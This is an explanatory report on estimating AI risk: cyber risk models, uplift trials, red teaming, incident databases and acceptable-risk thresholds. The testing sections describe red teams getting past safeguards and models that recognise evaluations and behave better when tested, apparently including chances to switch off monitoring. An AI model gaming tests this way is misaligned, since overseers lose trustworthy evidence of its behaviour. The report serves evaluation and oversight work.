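The nine scenarios ranged from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. In seven of them, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest relative increase was in email fraud by amateurs, where the language models playing experts predicted that AI would help with writing personal messages and researching victims. None of the four factors had the largest effect in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker never had the largest effect, partly because more attempts mean more chances of getting caught.

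The estimates fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, but this is only weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful. The language models did produce arguments that the AI of the time could hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if nothing else changes.

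Murray and colleagues give dollar figures for one scenario, in which criminal groups steal and lock smaller companies' data and demand a ransom. Their baseline assumes 10 groups that each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $800,000 of damage per success, which comes to about $102 million a year. Language models supplied the estimates for attacks aided by AI.

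| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $102 million and $103 million figures are not directly comparable, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the other is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose mean is much higher. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. The width of the ranges matters more here. In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

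The uncertainty in dollar terms grew with AI capability in almost every scenario. The human experts, who estimated only the ransom scenario for smaller companies, also gave more weight to extreme losses as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but the language models' estimates showed no such pattern.

In that scenario, the language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times smaller. In the actual comparison, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times the language models' estimate.

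The human estimates were an imperfect benchmark. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually be less certain and give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate for an AI-assisted attack was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

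Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the results are more useful for setting priorities. Even setting priorities requires caution, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on a language model's judgment and the study's "current" AI is more than a year old.

### Would it be better to ask for the total?

A simpler approach would be to describe a new AI model to the experts and ask how much damage a year they expect from it. They could then use everything they know about the model, whereas SaferAI's experts had to reason from the hardest puzzle it could solve. They could also allow for things the formula leaves out. Engineers who analyze a reactor know how its pumps and valves are connected, and much of their estimate comes from that knowledge. The cyber formula mostly multiplies guesses together, so it is less clear what the experts gain from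 using it.

SaferAI's researchers answer that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about than questions about the total, and agreed on them more readily. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because experts who agree on every part but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers have settled that question for them by choosing the formula. The researchers reply that experts asked for a total may each picture a different kind of attack, while experts asked narrow questions all discuss the same one, so any remaining disagreement is real.

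Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a question into steps has drawbacks. Someone who judges an outcome as a whole can draw on cases where attackers succeeded in ways that no list of steps includes. Even when the steps are narrow, experts may imagine different methods for each one, so the combined figure describes no attack that could really happen. Older research on expert judgment favours splitting questions, but SaferAI's team accept that it may not apply to models like theirs.

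Researchers could test the two approaches by putting each kind of question to comparable groups of experts and comparing the answers with recorded losses. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to correct the detailed ones, but has not had the time or money. Until someone runs this test, the case for splitting an estimate into parts is strongest where the user needs the parts. For example, a total doesn't tell a company which step of an attack to block. A regulator checking whether a model's expected harm exceeds some limit mainly needs the total, and splitting has not yet been shown to produce more accurate totals than asking for them directly.

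### Fixed defences and independent factors

SaferAI's formula holds defences constant while attackers improve. But companies that lose money to attacks spend more on security, the easiest victims eventually run out, and defenders can use AI to find their own software flaws first. In the worked example, if defenders halved the success rate, they would also halve the $8.1 million in harm. If high profits instead attracted twice as many attackers, the harm would rise to $16.2 million. Effects of this size can matter more than an error in any single step of the estimate.

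SaferAI's team agree that the static picture is probably the models' biggest weakness. They left defences out partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also think asking experts directly might work no better, since the experts would have to work out all these reactions in their heads.

The models also treat most factors as independent once the AI's test scores are fixed. Suppose each of the four factors in the worked example follows a lognormal distribution (symmetrical in ratio terms), with a 90% chance of lying between half and double its central value. If the factors are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the 90% range for the total runs from about $2 million to $32 million. If they all rise and fall together, it runs from about $0.5 million to $130 million. The central estimate is the same in both cases, so reporting it alone would hide this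 difference.

Statisticians can model links between factors, but somebody has to estimate each one. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that 5 factors form 10 pairs that might be linked, and 10 factors form 45. If experts guess the links badly, the extra detail may make the result worse. The workshop's participants leaned towards building several imperfect models with different assumptions and comparing them. If two models give different estimates of the total harm but the same safeguard reduces it most in both, a decision-maker can still act on that result.

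Two more gaps tend to make the estimates too low. Nine scenarios cannot cover all cyber attacks, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models give a lower bound. The experts also estimated average damage, and people are bad at accounting for rare, enormous losses when they estimate an average. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately and reporting the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, as on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. Since holding defences fixed may raise the estimates while these gaps lower them, nobody knows whether the total is too high or too low.

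### Checking the estimates against real harm

Insurers can compare a flood risk model with flood records. SaferAI had not compared its cyber models with real incident data when it published them. One of them predicts that criminal groups will each carry out many more ransom attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Others could check this prediction, because Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track attackers to notice.

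A fair test is still difficult because victims often keep attacks quiet and surveys disagree widely about the cost. AI systems and attackers' habits also change at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI capability. Attacks made without any help from AI are becoming harder to identify, which makes it harder to establish a baseline. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may eventually have to measure uplift in trials with recruited participants, some of whom work without AI. SaferAI has proposed registering its predictions before such trials so that it cannot adjust them afterwards.

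In the meantime, analysts can check whether a risk model is consistent. They can vary one input at a time to see which inputs affect the estimate, or test whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. SaferAI has shown that its language-model estimators respond sensibly when it changes the attacker's skill or the strength of the defences. But a risk model can pass all these tests and still be wrong by a factor of ten. Using language models as estimators is also circular, because they are the same kind of system as those being assessed. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still counted validation among the least developed parts of the field.

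### Biological risk and loss of control

Murray and colleagues also intend their method for biological and chemical weapons, and SaferAI has started work on these. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how the method could work for biological risk. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage of a hypothetical attack, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine their estimates. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, but biology experts would have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened. It would therefore matter even more how the experts are chosen, how they are trained to give probabilities and how their disagreements are handled. The panel would need experts in biological weapons and biodefence, as well as people who can interpret test results.

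The absence of past attacks sets only a high upper limit on the baseline probability. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in thirty years, its annual probability could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An assessor cannot tell from this record whether the true figure is 5% or 0.005%, a difference that matters if the attack could kill millions of people.

The method fits less well for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. This risk does not exist without AI, so there is no baseline to compare it with. There is also no shared catalogue of steps like the one SaferAI used for cyber attacks, and SaferAI's researchers are taking a more qualitative approach to this risk.

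Others have tried to measure warning signs instead. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives AI models a loss-of-control score and compares it with how often they fail in staged, contained scenarios, such as tests of covert behaviour or interaction between several AI systems. Across 13 leading models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84. With so few models, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, but even the lower end would make the score a useful predictor of behaviour in such tests. To turn the score into a risk estimate, an analyst would also need to know how often deployed systems meet similar conditions, how often people would catch the failure in time, and how much damage it would cause if they did not.

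## What can tests, trials and incident records say about how likely harm is?

Any estimate of AI risk needs evidence of how often things go wrong. Researchers get it by testing systems, running trials with human participants, trying products in the settings where people will use them, and collecting reports of past incidents. None of these methods measures the likelihood of harm directly, and each leaves a different gap in the evidence.

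| Evidence | What it measures | What an estimate of harm still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The share of set tasks a model does correctly | Who uses the model, for what, and what an error costs |
| Adversarial testing | Whether skilled testers can make a system do something it should refuse | How many people would try, and what they would do next |
| Uplift trial | How much better people do a task with the AI than without it | How many people would attempt the real thing, and what else would stop them |
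| Field test | How a system performs in one real setting | Whether other settings are similar, and how often rare failures happen |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | The unreported harm, and the amount of use |

### Benchmarks and NIST's test platform

Suppose the language model that reads nurses' notes for the sepsis alert answers 90 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on these particular questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The score is only an estimate of generalized accuracy, and with 100 questions the 95% range runs from about 83% to 94%. This range assumes that the benchmark's makers drew the questions at random from the larger population, which they did not do if they picked them by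 hand.

A model may also have seen the test questions during training, so NIST is keeping its questions secret. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme in which outside organisations supply a task and unpublished data, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. According to NIST's road map (2026), the programme started with three tests and results from one model, and should eventually have hundreds of tests. The first three, listed in NIST's *AITE Overview*, all involve interpreting images.

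| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

These scores measure performance, not harm. The detection cost function comes closest to a risk estimate, because functions of this type give missed events and false alarms different weights. A typical version is:

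expected cost = (share of scenes with an emergency × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (share without × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Model A misses 10% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary scenes. Model B misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 12%. If 1% of scenes show an emergency, model A does less harm on average, at 0.15 per scene against 0.17, where one false alarm counts as 1. If 2% do, model B does less, at 0.22 against 0.25. A quiet town and a busy one should therefore buy different models, but the test data don't show how common emergencies are in the buyer's town. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

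Some benchmarks are designed to measure danger more directly. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark produced through a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way for government agencies to judge a model's risk in chemistry.

Misuse is hard to test automatically because a person trying to misuse a model reads each refusal and tries something else. In draft guidance, NIST finds benchmarks most useful for structured tasks with answers that evaluators can check and that stay the same over time, ExecutiveGov reports. Benchmarks work less well where people take part.

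### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testers, often called red teams, imitate attackers by searching for a request, or a series of requests, that gets past a system's safeguards. Finding one proves that the failure can happen, but finding none doesn't rule it out, because the testers might have found one with more time. The PRA for AI project's page *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* therefore treats such evidence as a lower bound on how dangerous a model can be.

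The testers' success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will cause harm, since most never try. It may understate an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then reuse the method and post it online, after which the 0.1% figure no longer applies.

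### What a clean record proves

The same arithmetic limits what a tester can learn from seeing no failures. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent tests, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

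| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that made no mistakes in the 3,000 trials of NIST's public safety test could therefore fail 1,000 times in a million uses. For the hospital's appointment scheduler, 1,000 wrong bookings in a million would be a nuisance. If the sepsis alert missed 1,000 of every million sepsis cases, many patients could die, though probably far fewer than if nurses worked without the alert.

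The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. The bound only rules out, with 95% confidence, higher rates that would probably have produced a failure by now. A clean record is also less reassuring when many systems are tested. If 20 developers each submit a system with a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 3,000 tests without a failure, and a regulator who treats a clean record as a pass would approve it.

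One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%. A developer who repairs the fault and then passes all the same tests still cannot claim the 0.1% bound, because the repair was made to fit those tests. Claiming it would require 3,000 new tests with no failures.

The 3,000 tests also need to be separate. Evaluators often write a few situations and generate many versions of each by changing the names or the wording. If the 3,000 tests are 30 situations in 100 versions each, and a model that handles one version nearly always handles the rest, the tester learns little more than they would from 30 tests. The upper bound is then about 10%.

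### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the kinds of situations that were tested. Suppose the sepsis alert passes 3,000 tests based on adult patients, but 1% of the patients it monitors are children, for whom it fails a fifth of the time. Its overall failure rate is at least 0.2%, twice the upper bound of 0.1% calculated from the tests. Passing more tests on adults would lower the calculated bound without changing the real rate.

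Test results can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. Developers have seen models remark, in their written reasoning, that a task looks like an evaluation. A model that behaves better when it notices this will fail less often in tests than in use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests, always behaves well in those, and treats the rest as ordinary work. Only 300 of the 3,000 tests then show how it behaves in ordinary work, and the upper bound on its failure rate there is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, a clean record places no limit on the failure rate in real use.

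Testers usually don't know what share of tests the model recognised as tests. Counting the remarks about being tested in its reasoning gives a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. A remark also doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. To check for that, evaluators can run matched pairs of tasks, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the failure rates. They can also build tests from real tasks, or check a sample of real use for failures. Rare emergencies are difficult to cover with either method, because they are hard to imitate convincingly and ordinary use provides few examples.

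The possibility that a model behaves differently in tests than in use matters more for severe risks than for everyday errors. There is no obvious reason why a model would book hospital appointments differently in a test, and the hospital would soon notice if it did. Tests for dangerous behaviour often include unusual opportunities to misbehave, such as a chance to switch off monitoring, and these may make the test easier for the model to detect.

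### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials show what people can do with a model, which tests of the model alone do not. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give both the same task, but let only one group use the AI. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. SaferAI had to ask experts to guess the uplift for its cyber risk models.

Suppose researchers test whether a chatbot helps people break into computers by giving volunteers a weekend and a closed practice network with a planted flaw. They must decide what the control group may use. If it gets no help at all, the chatbot's measured benefit would include advice that any search engine would have given. If it gets the ordinary internet, its members may use AI anyway, through another chatbot or the AI answers that search engines now provide, and the trial would then understate the uplift from AI as a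 whole. Ordinary internet access can still be the right comparison for a regulator deciding whether to restrict one model, since attackers would also have the alternatives.

The outcome a test measures has to be close to the harm without causing it. A quiz about computer security would be easy to mark, but people can know a lot about break-ins and still be unable to carry one out. Breaking into a practice network is a better measure, though it still leaves out steps such as choosing a victim and avoiding arrest.

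A trial comparing people with and without a chatbot needs larger groups when success is rare. If 10% of people succeed without the chatbot and 20% with it, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the figures are 1% and 2%, they need about 2,300 in each. With only 20 in each group, they might see two successes without the chatbot and four with it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +32 percentage points. They could correctly report "no significant uplift", but the trial would not have ruled out a very large effect.

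Participants' skill matters just as much. In the invented figures below, the chatbot triples novices' success rate but raises professionals' rate only slightly in relative terms.

| Participants | Success without the chatbot | Success with it | People who would attempt an attack | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 3% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Professionals | 50% | 60% | 100 | 10 |

If a professional's attack does ten times as much damage as a novice's, most of the extra harm comes from the professionals. A trial measures only the two success rates. Researchers have to find the number of attackers and the damage per attack elsewhere, then combine them with the success rates in a risk model. It is also easier to recruit students for a weekend than professionals for several months.

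*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adopts a 2002 framework that divides questions about a trial into four kinds of validity. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the claimed effect, and data from 20 people per group may not. Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference or something else did, such as the control group giving up early because it felt cheated. Construct validity concerns whether the task measures the ability that matters, and external validity concerns whether the result holds for other people and places. The paper adds a fifth principle, which includes transparency and repeatability.

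Repeating an uplift trial is unusually hard. By the time researchers have recruited participants, run the trial and published the results, the developer may have replaced the model, and people will have had more practice with AI. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on these trials and collected their suggested remedies. These include standard task libraries and numbered versions of the test infrastructure, which would let a later team set the same tasks and know what had changed.

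Common rules for these trials are still at an early stage. CAISSI released its first public draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. A regulator who wanted to use a given level of uplift as a trigger would need such rules, because without them two laboratories could get different results for the same model by choosing different control groups.

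### Field tests

In a field test, people try a system in the place where they will use it. The hospital could run the sepsis alert for three months with its warnings hidden from staff, and then compare the warnings with the patients' diagnoses. The patients are real, so the test includes the children and the unusual cases that a laboratory test might have left out.

If the sepsis alert monitors 3,000 patients and 5% of them develop sepsis, only 150 patients provide evidence about missed cases. Even if the hospital finds no missed cases among them, the upper bound on the alert's miss rate is 2%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 sepsis patients would give. If the hospital's records would reveal only half of any missed cases, the bound doubles to 4%.

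A silent test hides the warnings from nurses, so it can't show how they would respond. If the hospital shows nurses the warnings, it can learn whether they ignore too many or stop checking patients the alert hasn't flagged. But staff who know about a trial may be more careful than they will be a year later, and a failure can hurt someone once nurses are using the warnings. Results may also differ at hospitals with other patients, staffing levels or record systems.

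### Incident reports are counts without denominators

Incident reports cover what tests miss, including uses that no developer thought of. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and human editors review them. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop in May 2026, gave its total after eight years as 6,173. This is not a count of harmful events, since several reports can describe the same one. Nor can anyone turn it into a failure rate without knowing how much people used the systems involved and how many failures went unreported:

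reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

In the invented example below, reported incidents double from 100 to 200 while use of a system triples from 10 million to 30 million. Whether the system has become safer depends on the share of incidents that people report.

| Share reported, first year → second year | Actual incidents | Incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|
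| 1% → 1% | 10,000 → 20,000 | 1,000 → 667 |
| 1% → 2% | 10,000 → 10,000 | 1,000 → 333 |
| 2% → 1% | 5,000 → 20,000 | 500 → 667 |

The reports look the same in all three cases, even though the system has become safer per use in the first two and more dangerous in the third.

Nobody knows what share of harmful AI incidents is reported, but it is probably small. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a talk at the same workshop, noted that most harmful incidents go unreported. Those that reach a database are unlikely to be typical. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Incident 6 in the AI Incident Database, posted racist messages publicly on Twitter under a famous company's name. But someone who misses out on a job because of a faulty screening program may never learn that a program was involved. A difference in the number of reports between these two types of harm would mostly reflect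 how visible they are.

Even experts who study AI risk have little evidence for estimating harm that has already happened. One expert whom Thompson quotes estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

The counts also depend on how incidents are defined. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories for NIST's work (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). An AI cybersecurity incident is an event that endangers the security of an AI system or its data, even if the danger is only imminent. An AI-induced incident is one in which the development, use or malfunction of AI caused harm. Under these working definitions, an attack on the sepsis alert could count before it hurt anyone, but a case that the alert missed and a nurse caught in time would not. Excluding such near misses discards useful evidence, because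 they are more common than disasters and would reveal a rising failure rate sooner.

Companies also have reasons not to share incident records. McGregor pointed out that the records engineers need to make a product safer are the same ones that matter for product liability. Companies share information about security flaws more readily, because they all gain from stopping attackers. He suggested that governments, which use many AI systems, have their own reason to collect records of accidents and malfunctions.

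Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, drew on aviation, where investigators analyse reports systematically and staff can report in confidence. Turri proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. A duty to report would make the share of incidents reported larger and more stable, although anonymous reports are harder to investigate and to check for duplicates. Turri also proposed linking incident reports to public registries of AI systems. The number of systems in operation would give a rough denominator for incident rates, but it would count a system with ten users the same as one with ten million.

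Analysts can sometimes learn the direction of a trend without knowing the exact rate. McGregor described a method that classifies harm and exposure separately as rising or falling. He gives self-driving cars as an example of rising exposure and falling harm per mile. Their use is naturally measured in miles, and crashes are hard to hide. Chatbots have no comparable unit, because a thousand conversations about recipes and a thousand about suicide involve very different exposure to harm.

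More than 400 people attended the workshop, and NIST published the findings in November as an internal report, IR 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work includes monitoring and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST may also produce resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. Better reporting would improve the count of failures, but a failure rate also requires a count of uses. A company can get that count from its logs for models that run on its own servers.

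## How much risk from AI is acceptable, and who decides?

A measured failure rate can't settle what to do until someone decides how much failure to accept. Suppose the hospital's field test finds that the sepsis alert misses 4% of cases. The hospital keeps the alert if it tolerates up to 5%, but has to improve it or switch it off if it tolerates only 2%. More testing would make the 4% estimate more precise, but the hospital would still have to choose its tolerance.

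Nobody has set an acceptable level of risk for most AI systems. NIST leaves that decision to each organisation. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Regulators of older technologies set numerical levels of acceptable risk decades ago.

### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and UK safety law

| Regulator | Limit | Unit |
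|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration | Failure that would prevent safe flight and landing: below 1 in 1 billion | Per flight hour |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Damage to the reactor core: below 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive, for workers | Death: unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 | Per person per year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive, for the public | Death: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Per person per year |

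Murray and colleagues calculate that the aviation limit amounts to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The nuclear figure is a benchmark that guides the regulator's decisions. If 400 reactors only just met it, one core would be damaged every 25 years on average. The limits also count different things. The accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reactor's core but killed nobody.

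When a risk to the public falls between the two British levels, whoever creates it must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a regulator values preventing one death at £2 million. A safeguard that costs £3 million and prevents one death would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it. ALARP would not require the same safeguard at £100 million, because the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say the rule is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

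None of these numbers can be applied directly to AI, because each depends on its unit. A chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day could have a catastrophic failure every day and still meet a limit of one per billion conversations, even though that limit sounds as strict as the one for aviation.

### How regulators derive a limit

One method is to look at the risks people already accept. About 41,000 people died on US roads in 2023, or roughly 1 in 8,000 residents, and most Americans still travel by car. But drivers get something in return, have some control over the danger, and might well prefer safer roads. It is fairer to compare two ways of getting the same benefit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Centre for the Governance of AI, GovAI, 2024) that US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. The sepsis alert can likewise be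 compared with a ward where nurses work without it. A general-purpose model has no single alternative to compare it with, because it does so many different things.

Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Many have ended up with the same limit on an individual's yearly risk of death, one in a million. Their limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people vary much more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion. British rules for transporting dangerous substances were at the lenient end. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels rejected a probability 1,000 times lower than one the British rules accepted. Anyone who copies a limit for AI therefore has to justify which industry or country they copy it from.

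Cost-benefit analysis weighs the expected harm of an activity against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Few regulators have done this systematically, but shipping regulators have tried. They used aviation, which has good data and a good safety record, to estimate how much company revenue should accompany each death. To use made-up figures, if airlines earned $2 billion for every death, a shipping sector with $20 billion in annual revenue could have ten deaths a year. This works badly for AI because a free chatbot may bring in little money while helping millions of people. Koessler and colleagues also point out that revenue may not reflect scientific advances. The method would also allow a company more deaths if it increased its revenue by raising prices.

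Regulators can also ask the public how much risk is acceptable, through surveys or consultations. US nuclear regulators consulted the public on their safety goals. The answers may depend on the wording, since an annual risk of one in a million sounds smaller than the equivalent 100 deaths a year in a population of 100 million.

A limit means little until the regulator says which risks it covers, whatever method was used to set it. US rocket launches used to have three limits, each of 30 in a million, for harm from debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same as the old limits added up. An AI regulator that allowed a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of each of 20 kinds of catastrophe would be accepting a total risk of about 1 in 500 a year.

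### One person's risk and everyone's

A one-in-a-million yearly risk of death is small for any one person. If 100 million people use an AI system and each runs that risk, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. The same expected toll can arise in very different ways:

| What happens | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Each user's yearly risk | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
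| Separate errors that each kill one user | Near certain | 100 in total | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| A faulty update | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| A failure across many hospitals and power grids | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

Many regulators therefore set both an individual limit, which caps the risk to any one person, and a societal limit, which usually caps the chance that a single event kills a group of people. The system in the top row could meet both, because no user's risk is above one in a million and no single event kills more than one person. A regulator who objects to 100 scattered deaths a year needs a third limit on the total number of deaths.

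Some societal limits fall faster than the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues give the Dutch nuclear industry's formula:

highest acceptable yearly probability of 10 × N deaths = 1 in 100,000 ÷ N²

| Deaths | Dutch limit | Limit that falls in proportion to deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

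The proportional limit allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year at every accident size, while the Dutch limit allows ten times fewer with each row. The argument for the stricter limit is that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole town, so it does more damage than the same number of separate deaths. The argument against it is that the money spent on preventing one large accident might save more people if it were spent on preventing small ones.

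The Dutch formula sets extremely low limits for the worst AI scenarios. For a million deaths, the limit would be one in a million billion per year, and no test or expert could show that an AI model met it. A regulator who applied the formula literally would have to ban every model that had any conceivable path to such a disaster.

### From a risk limit to a capability trigger

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk limits for AI mainly to decide where to put capability triggers, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Their method has three steps:

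1. Set a limit on the risk.
2. Build a risk model that links what an AI model can do to the harm it might cause.
3. Find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and put the trigger there or below.

Suppose a regulator decides that no AI model may add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a cyber attack that does over $1 billion of damage. The risk model suggests that an AI model without safeguards would add 1 in 5,000 if it solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, 1 in 1,500 if it solves 60%, and 1 in 200 if it solves 80%. The regulator could set the trigger at 60%, which leaves some margin. A developer whose model solved 80% would need safeguards that cut the added risk at least fivefold.

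After that, the developer's everyday decisions depend on a test score, which is much easier to measure than a risk. The limit still gives a reason for setting the trigger at 60% rather than 90%. It also lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently. If the triggers for cyber attacks and biological weapons come from the same limit on expected deaths, neither danger gets stricter treatment by accident. And because the company commits to the limit before estimating the added risk, it cannot adjust the limit afterward to make the estimate acceptable.

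Koessler and colleagues would not base decisions on the risk limit alone, because the estimates behind it are unreliable. A company might leave a trigger unchanged if it has good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability brings large benefits. Developers could also compare a new model's estimated risk directly with the limit. Exceeding it would lead to a warning to the board or the regulator, or an extra round of evaluations, but not automatically to a ban. Koessler and colleagues would give risk limits more weight as estimates improve.

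Touzet and colleagues gave risk limits a more direct role in 2025. They outlined a process in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the result with a tolerance fixed in advance before certifying an AI model for deployment. They also found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees for advanced AI, because its internal workings come from training rather than part-by-part design. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely more heavily on probability estimates than those industries do, with less data to support them. This is a reason to keep to Koessler and colleagues' more cautious version for now.

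### What AI companies say they will accept

Companies accept some risk whenever they release a model, but they seldom say how much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the documents in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. For a high score on risk tolerance, a company had to state the most risk it would accept, preferably as a probability and a severity, and explain how it arrived at that level. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and the other nine below 10%.

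The main omission was probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For misuse, xAI's figures were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. Neither company said how likely such harm could be before it would hold back a model, so a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance would both fit the wording. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it considered its capability levels for that risk exploratory. Almost no company described a process for choosing how much risk to tolerate, such as asking outsiders.

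Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI applied a demanding standard drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they scored companies on what they had written rather than what they did. They also calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best passage on every point would score 75% for risk governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes risk tolerance. Companies could therefore improve their governance by copying one another, but they have no good example to follow for tolerances.

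Scores can also fall. xAI scored 57% for risk tolerance on similar criteria in *Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Differences in scoring may explain part of the drop to 13%, but xAI also replaced its draft framework in August 2025, and Stelling and colleagues found the final version weaker in several respects.

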